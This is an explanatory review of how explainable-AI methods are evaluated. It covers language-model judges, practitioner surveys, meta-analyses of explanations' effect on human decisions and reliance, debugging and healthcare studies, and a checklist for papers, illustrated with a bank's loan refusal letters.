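Tests with people are slow, and automatic metrics don't measure whether anyone understands the explanation. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) tried having a language model rate explanations instead. They trained four kinds of model on artificial data and on three real datasets about tumours, phone customers and house prices. They explained the results with SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals and two global methods. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity,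 actionability and faithfulness. It gave ratings in four roles: machine learning developer, data scientist, manager and end user. The study produced 17,252 sets of ratings.

SHAP got the highest ratings for faithfulness, counterfactuals for clarity and actionability, and permutation importance for simplicity. (Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values and measures how much accuracy drops.) Ratings averaged 5.7 for clarity but only 2.9 for actionability. GPT-5.4 generally gave the lowest marks when playing the role of an end user.

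To validate the language model's ratings, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues asked 48 people recruited online to judge six explanations of one phone customer's case. The main comparison used the four text-only explanations, which gave 32 pairs of average ratings with a rank correlation of 0.69. Much of this correlation could reflect agreement that explanations are clearer than they are actionable. For single qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, where people and the model ranked the explanations in nearly opposite orders. These single-quality figures are unreliable because each is based on only four explanations.

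The faithfulness ratings deserve the least trust. GPT-5.4 could not run the models it was judging, so it could not check an explanation against them. It was told which method had produced each explanation, and the method accounted for about 87% of the variation in its faithfulness ratings. It may largely have been repeating claims about SHAP and LIME from its training texts. Its ratings for SHAP and LIME were almost uncorrelated with the results of a deletion test (−0.13). They correlated with stability at up to 0.75, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME, which could explain the correlation. The human raters couldn't check the models either, so their agreement with GPT-5.4 isn't evidence that its faithfulness ratings are accurate.

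Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues see language models as a way to screen many explanations before testing a few with people. That seems right for simplicity and clarity, which a reader can judge from the text. The bank could use a language model to find confusing sentences in its letters, but it should test faithfulness by running the loan model.

### Could one benchmark serve every use?

A common benchmark would give the field the clear sign of progress it lacks and make it harder for authors to pick the metric on which their method does best.

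The disagreements above make a single ranking of explanation methods hard to defend. A developer looking for a fault may need scores that predict how the model responds to many changes, while an applicant needs one or two changes that would reverse the decision. Combining the results into one score would require weights, and Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine metrics. A shared set of minimum checks is more realistic. For example, a saliency method that gives the same map for a trained and a random network is useless for explaining to any audience what the network learned.

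Moshkovitz and colleagues also reject a universal benchmark, because tasks, users and criteria of success vary too much. They want researchers to treat every automatic measure as a hypothesis about a particular human task. If people do the task better with explanations that score higher, the measure can replace human participants in later tests of that task. Otherwise, researchers should drop it for that purpose. This proposal takes up the question that Doshi-Velez and Kim left open in 2017. They had imagined a large table showing how well people performed with each method on each real task, but recognised that each cell would need an expensive experiment.

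The bank could fill in one cell for its refusal letters by writing several versions, scoring each with an automatic measure, and giving them to volunteers playing the applicant. The volunteers would have £5,000 to spend and would choose what to change before reapplying. The bank would then run the changed applications through the model and count the approvals.

The deletion test would probably fail this trial. The SHAP scores get the best possible deletion result when features are removed by averaging over applicants, but volunteers who read the scores as separate penalties would not repay the debt. A measure of how often the suggested change reverses the decision should do better, since that is what the volunteers need to know. The bank could then use that measure for each monthly version of the model without recruiting new volunteers. It would have to repeat the experiment if the letters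 or their readers changed much. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that such measures can't fully replace tests with people.

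## Do practitioners follow good practice, and do explanations help people?

Few teams run a trial like the one proposed for the bank's letters. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method, and only four had tested the method in a user study. The table gives the main answers, and respondents could choose more than one.

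| Question | Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you choose this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 18 (52.9%) |
| | Popular | 16 (47.1%) |
| | Backed by rigorous research | 10 (29.4%) |
| How did you check that the explanations were correct? | Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 (44.1%) |
| | Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 (38.2%) |
| | Used a quantitative metric | 12 (35.3%) |
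| | Did not check | 8 (23.5%) |
| What difficulties did you have? | Did not know how to check quality | 15 (44.1%) |
| | Understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 15 (44.1%) |
| | Fitting the method into existing work | 13 (38.2%) |
| How far did the method help? | Significantly | 15 (44.1%) |
| | Moderately | 11 (32.4%) |

Of the eight who did not check, five assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and three were unsure. The most common check was a comparison with expert knowledge, which tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than faithful, so the share who never tested faithfulness is probably higher than 23.5%.

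Yet 26 of the 34 (76.5%) said the method had helped at least moderately, and only one said it had not helped at all. An explanation can help even without formal tests. A developer who sees that a classifier relies on the word "Posting" can remove the word and watch the output change, and the explanation is then useful even if its other scores were wrong. But these people were judging their own projects, and nobody checked whether the projects went better as a result.

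These figures from Moshkovitz and colleagues exclude nine other respondents, who had used only inherently interpretable models. All nine said the models had helped, seven of them significantly, and six had chosen their method because of its research backing. This fits Rudin's case for interpretable models, but nine people are too few to provide strong support.

### How far can one trust so small a survey?

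With 34 respondents, the survey would have wide margins of error even if the sample were random. The share of the population who do not know how to check quality (44.1% of the sample) could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%, and the share who do not check for anything (23.5%) from 12% to 40%. The sample was also not random, and about 71% of respondents worked at universities and 18% in industry, so the low figure for regulatory compliance as a goal (8.8%) may not hold for companies. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

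They also claim more than their data support when they write that practitioners ignore quantitative metrics because these lack proven relevance to their work. A third of the respondents used such a metric, and the published answers include no reasons why the others did not.

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language-processing models, about two-thirds of them in industry. All 15 had used SHAP, LIME or both, but 11 said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. This is consistent with the 76.5%, because a method can help moderately and still be insufficient, and text is harder to explain than tables. The interviewees complained of slow calculations, unmaintained software and unclear legal requirements, and said the usual methods were infeasible for large language models.

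Two older, larger studies appeared in 2020. Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations and found that most explanation tools in use served the engineers who built the models rather than the people affected by them. The best observational evidence comes from Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, who watched 11 data scientists use interpretability tools on data with planted faults and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Enthusiasm for a tool is therefore weak evidence that its users understand it, which is a good reason to look at experiments.

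### How much do explanations improve decisions?

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each, people had to choose the right answer from a few options, and the researchers counted how often they did. Different groups of participants worked with no help, with an AI system's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Haag expressed the results as standardised mean differences:

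effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ. Suppose the bank's clerks get 70% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An effect of 0.5 would then equal 5 percentage points.

People given an AI prediction and an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). Most of that gain seems to come from the prediction. In the comparisons that isolate the explanation (7,706 participants), adding one to a prediction improved performance by only 0.09. For the clerks, this would be about one extra correct decision in a hundred.

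| Comparisons included | Effect of adding an explanation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Studies with a higher risk of bias produced larger effects. Haag rated this risk by how researchers assigned participants to groups, whom they excluded afterwards, and whether they might have reported results selectively. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero, so the true average benefit is probably very small.

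The differences between types of explanation were not statistically significant. The result for counterfactuals also provides little evidence about the bank's letters, because the participants were classifying cases, whereas a rejected applicant already knows the classification and wants to change it. Haag had to exclude other uses of explanations too, including tasks where people predict what a model will do and experiments where they saw explanations only afterwards, to learn from them.

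An average near zero can hide real effects in both directions. Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation between the comparisons. Haag suspects that the fit between the task and the form of the explanation matters more than the type of explanation. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure fit, so it cannot confirm this.

### Do people rely on the AI at the right times?

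The overall accuracy of people who make decisions with an AI's help depends on how often they follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers call doing both "appropriate reliance". An explanation can make people better at one and worse at the other.

| | Model right in 80 cases | Model wrong in 20 cases | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | Clerks follow it in 68 | Clerks overrule it in 8 | 76 |
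| Prediction and explanation | Clerks follow it in 72 | Clerks overrule it in 5 | 77 |

The explanation raises the clerks' accuracy by one percentage point, but they catch fewer of the model's mistakes. With a model that was right in only 70 cases, the explanation would lower their accuracy from 71.5% to 70.5%. A bank that employs clerks to catch mistakes should therefore look at their accuracy on the cases where the model is wrong, as well as their overall accuracy.

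In experiments reported in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), participants answered questions about activities in videos with an AI system's help. The AI's answers improved their performance only when accompanied by accurate explanations, and participants did worse with inaccurate explanations than with no explanations.

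Expertise offers some protection. A 2026 study of skin disease compared several kinds of AI support for lay people and primary care doctors. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* lists these as a prediction with a confidence figure, similar images, a heatmap, and a plain-language explanation from a language model. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lay people became more accurate, but largely because they deferred to the AI. They trusted the language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing.

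Wrong advice did not mislead the doctors, but they gained little from the explanations. Digital Health Insights, apparently describing the same study, reports that trained clinicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% with a language model's explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that the explanations did harm.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to give explanations to the public, because the people who most need help judging an AI's answer are also the most easily persuaded by a fluent explanation.

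### Where explanations have helped

The strongest favourable results come from tasks where people can check the explanation. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested heatmaps with electronics factory workers looking for defective products in photographs and with radiologists reading chest X-rays. Both groups did better with heatmaps than with the AI's prediction alone. In the factory, heatmaps cut the median error rate to about a fifth of its level with the prediction alone. They also made non-experts more precise, and the paper reports that decisions took about 4.5 seconds per image with or without them.

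A heatmap on a circuit board shows the worker where to look. If the marked area has a scratch, the verdict is probably right, and if the area is clean, the worker can overrule it. A clerk can't use the bank's two SHAP scores to check the decision this way, because nothing in the application shows whether the applicant would have repaid. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued more generally in 2023 that explanations rarely help people outperform an AI unless they make its answer easier to verify.

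Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a related idea the same year in five experiments, in which 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. When checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to check it. This helps explain the small average effect in Haag's analysis, although nobody seems to have sorted those 33 experiments by how easily participants could check the answers.

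Doctors have also benefited from explanations in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three types of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

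Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). The list of possible diagnoses had no clear benefit, although it was about as long as the step-by-step reasoning, so more text was not enough by itself.

Part of the 7.2-point advantage may come from more accurate diagnoses rather than from the explanations, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly that way and 75% otherwise. If all the radiologists had copied its answers without reading the reasons, the groups would still have differed by 5 points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for experience and similar traits, the advantage over the bare diagnosis was no longer significant at the 5% level. A separate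 adjustment for decision time and text length cut the advantage to 2.5 points, though this may remove part of the real effect, since step-by-step reasoning is bound to be longer. A cleaner test would show both groups the same diagnoses and vary only the reasons.

The experiment also did not test whether GPT-4's stated steps matched its internal computation. A radiologist can check a medical argument against the scan and benefit from it even if the model reached its diagnosis another way. A good justification, in the ISO/IEC sense, was perhaps enough here, but a developer who needed to know why the model had failed would need more.

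### Do explanations help people find faults in models?

Debugging was a goal for about half of the respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, but researchers have run fewer controlled experiments on it than on decision-making. In one of the earliest, reported in the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, ten trusted the classifier and twelve mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no separate control group, but a change this large is hard to dismiss.

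A classifier's reliance on snow is an easy fault to find because anyone can see snow and name it. In 2020 Julius Adebayo and colleagues planted various defects in image classifiers and asked people whether the classifiers were fit for use. Participants mostly failed to identify the defective models from attribution maps and relied on the models' predictions instead. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested the harder case where the user does not know in advance what the fault might be. The explanation methods were ineffective, especially for faults that are hard to see, such as a slight blur. Attribution methods also sometimes suggested a fault in models that did not have it.

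So explanations are better for confirming a suspected problem than for discovering an unknown one. A bank that suspects that its model relies on postcodes can use explanations to check for this, but finding no such reliance would not rule out other problems.

### What do the healthcare studies measure?

Medicine has produced many user evaluations of explainable AI, but most cannot show whether explanations would lead to better decisions for patients. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* covers 82 papers, which had 34.5 participants on average. About half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer, and a study that small can reliably detect only very large effects. If the true effect of an explanation is 0.09 standard deviations, an experiment would need nearly 2,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

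The choice of outcomes is a bigger problem. Fifty of the 82 papers concerned decision support, but only 23 measured how well people performed the task, and two measured how far they relied on the system. Around thirty measured trust, mostly through questionnaires. More trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, and the lay people in the dermatology study trusted wrong explanations too. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 studies from many fields, also found that researchers usually measure reliance by what people do and trust by what they report, and that there are few standard scales.

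Many of the healthcare papers also measured understanding, usually by asking participants whether they understood. Only two papers used questionnaires that tested how participants thought the model worked. The reviewers find this surprising because people tend to overestimate their own understanding. They also distinguish understanding an explanation from understanding the model. Doctors may read a bar chart of SHAP scores correctly without knowing how the model combines the features, just as an applicant may read the bank's two scores correctly without knowing how its model works.

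Nearly all the studies tested people with medical training, and only three looked at how people with a particular condition responded to explanations. For 107 of the 116 participant groups, the papers did not show that the group knew both medicine and machine learning, and most did not record knowledge of machine learning. Participants' backgrounds matter because the dermatology results suggest that the same explanation can affect experts and lay people differently.

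### What makes an explanation actionable?

In earlier sections, an actionable explanation was one that told a rejected applicant what to change. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, use the word more broadly for an explanation that helps whoever uses the system take practical action. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers, showing each a mock-up of an AI tool. The doctors had to choose a drug dose for a patient who was also seeing other doctors, and the teachers had to place students in computer science courses. All described what they would do and what information they would need.

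The interviews yielded 12 categories of information and 60 actions. Mansi and colleagues group the actions into three kinds:

- actions inside the system, such as opening a patient's record or messaging a colleague;
- actions outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist or talking to a student's parents;
- changes of mind, such as trusting the output more.

A team can use the catalogue to specify what it expects people to do with an explanation, and then test whether they do it. If a clerk learns that the model used a debt figure of £15,000, the bank might expect the clerk to compare that figure with the applicant's latest statement. The bank could then record how often clerks do this, and remove or redesign the information if they never do. Many of the actions in the catalogue involved contacting someone else, which few explanation methods make easier. A clerk might find the credit agency's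 phone number more useful than a more precise SHAP score.

The catalogue lists what 14 people said they would do with a non-interactive screen. Clerks with a queue of applications may do much less in practice. The catalogue also draws on people who operate such systems, not on the patients and students whom the decisions affect. The third group of actions is the most doubtful, because if "trusting the output more" counts as an action, a designer can make an explanation actionable just by making it persuasive.

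Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that most explanation methods reveal something about a model without specifying which part of the system a person may change in response. What a person may change depends on their role. A clerk can correct a wrong debt figure but cannot retrain the model, while a developer can do both. A doctor who disagrees with a heatmap often has no way to tell the people who maintain the model, in which case a better heatmap would not help.

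### A five-point checklist for papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that authors and reviewers ask five questions about every paper on explainability. The last column of the table shows how they apply to an invented paper about software that writes refusal letters.

| Question | Common failing | In the invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define its goal precisely, for a stated use and audience? | A circular or missing definition | Find the smallest change in income or debt that reverses a refusal |
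| Could an experiment refute its claims? | Claims treated as self-evident | "Applicants who make the change will be approved" |
| Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal? | A convincing picture offered as proof | Run every changed application through the loan model |
| Does it describe a concrete application? | "Helps trust" | Letters to people whom a bank has refused a loan |
| Does it test the method with people in the intended setting? | Only synthetic metrics | Applicants read the letter and choose what to change |

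Where a test with people is impossible, they accept an automatic measure already validated for the task. They concede that perhaps no existing paper meets all five conditions, although each has been met by at least one. They also want reviewers to treat a well-formulated problem or a good evaluation as a contribution in its own right, because authors who expect credit only for new methods will keep producing them.

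The checklist is short and asks for the right things, but it exempts research on the inside of neural networks if the main aim is scientific understanding. That is reasonable in principle, but an author could introduce a sparse autoencoder as a safety tool and then avoid a reviewer's request for a user study by claiming the work is pure science.

The checklist is also meant for judging papers, whereas many of the problems in the survey arise after a method is published. The LIME paper would do fairly well on the checklist because Ribeiro and colleagues stated an objective, tested faithfulness on models whose important features they knew, and ran several experiments with people. Under the first question, Moshkovitz and colleagues could fairly object that the paper never specifies what LIME's choice of neighbourhood is supposed to mean. But no checklist for authors would have stopped others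 from adopting LIME because it was popular and never checking its output.

### Should definitions come before new methods?

The checklist reflects a broader demand that researchers settle definitions and evaluation before they develop more methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not want method development to stop, but they argue that it has outpaced this work so much that results no longer build on one another. For example, the 24 mentions of feature attribution in their survey were spread over 16 techniques, and users have little guidance for choosing among them. Moshkovitz and colleagues also discuss three possible objections to their argument.

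Some would argue that the field is too immature for foundations. If many of today's methods are broken, a theory built on them would preserve their faults, and researchers would do better to abandon them and explore. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they mean frameworks of goals and tests that future methods would also have to satisfy, not theorems about existing methods. This reply is convincing for evaluation, because researchers can't abandon bad methods without a way to recognise them. Adebayo's randomisation test exposed faulty saliency maps without a general theory of explanation. The reply is less convincing for definitions. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders could hardly have defined a "concept" properly before looking at what networks contain, and an early definition might have sent them looking for the wrong thing.

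A more practical objection is that quick empirical work helps people now, while foundations may take years to produce anything usable. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that neglecting the foundations is short-sighted, because good principles lead to larger and more lasting advances and prevent wasted effort on dead ends. This is their weakest reply, since they predict a benefit without offering evidence. Their own survey gives the objection some support, as most respondents found explanations helpful without agreed definitions. The factory experiment also needed no theory of explanation, because it measured success by counting missed defects. But quick work is useful only if someone measures the result, and eight of the 34 respondents had not checked their explanations at all. A fast experiment with a clear task and a real outcome would satisfy most of the checklist, so the two sides disagree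 less about such work than they appear to.

The last objection is that consensus will emerge from the methods themselves, as it did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that explainability, unlike deep learning, lacks a clear sign of progress. The survey strengthens this reply. Some consensus has already formed around SHAP and LIME, but respondents chose methods for convenience and popularity more often than for research backing, so their agreement does not show that the methods work. On particular tasks, however, researchers could measure progress by comparing how many defects workers find, or how many wrong diagnoses doctors overrule, with each method.

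Journals and conferences could therefore adopt parts of the checklist now. Stating the audience, the claim and the result that would refute it takes an author only a few paragraphs, and testing faithfulness usually takes only computing time. Trials in the intended setting are expensive, so it makes sense to require them mainly of papers that claim to help people make decisions. A standard definition of a good explanation is much harder to justify at present. The heatmap that helped factory workers find scratches would be useless to someone who has been refused a loan, and a definition loose enough to cover both cases would be too vague to help the bank write its letter to the applicant.
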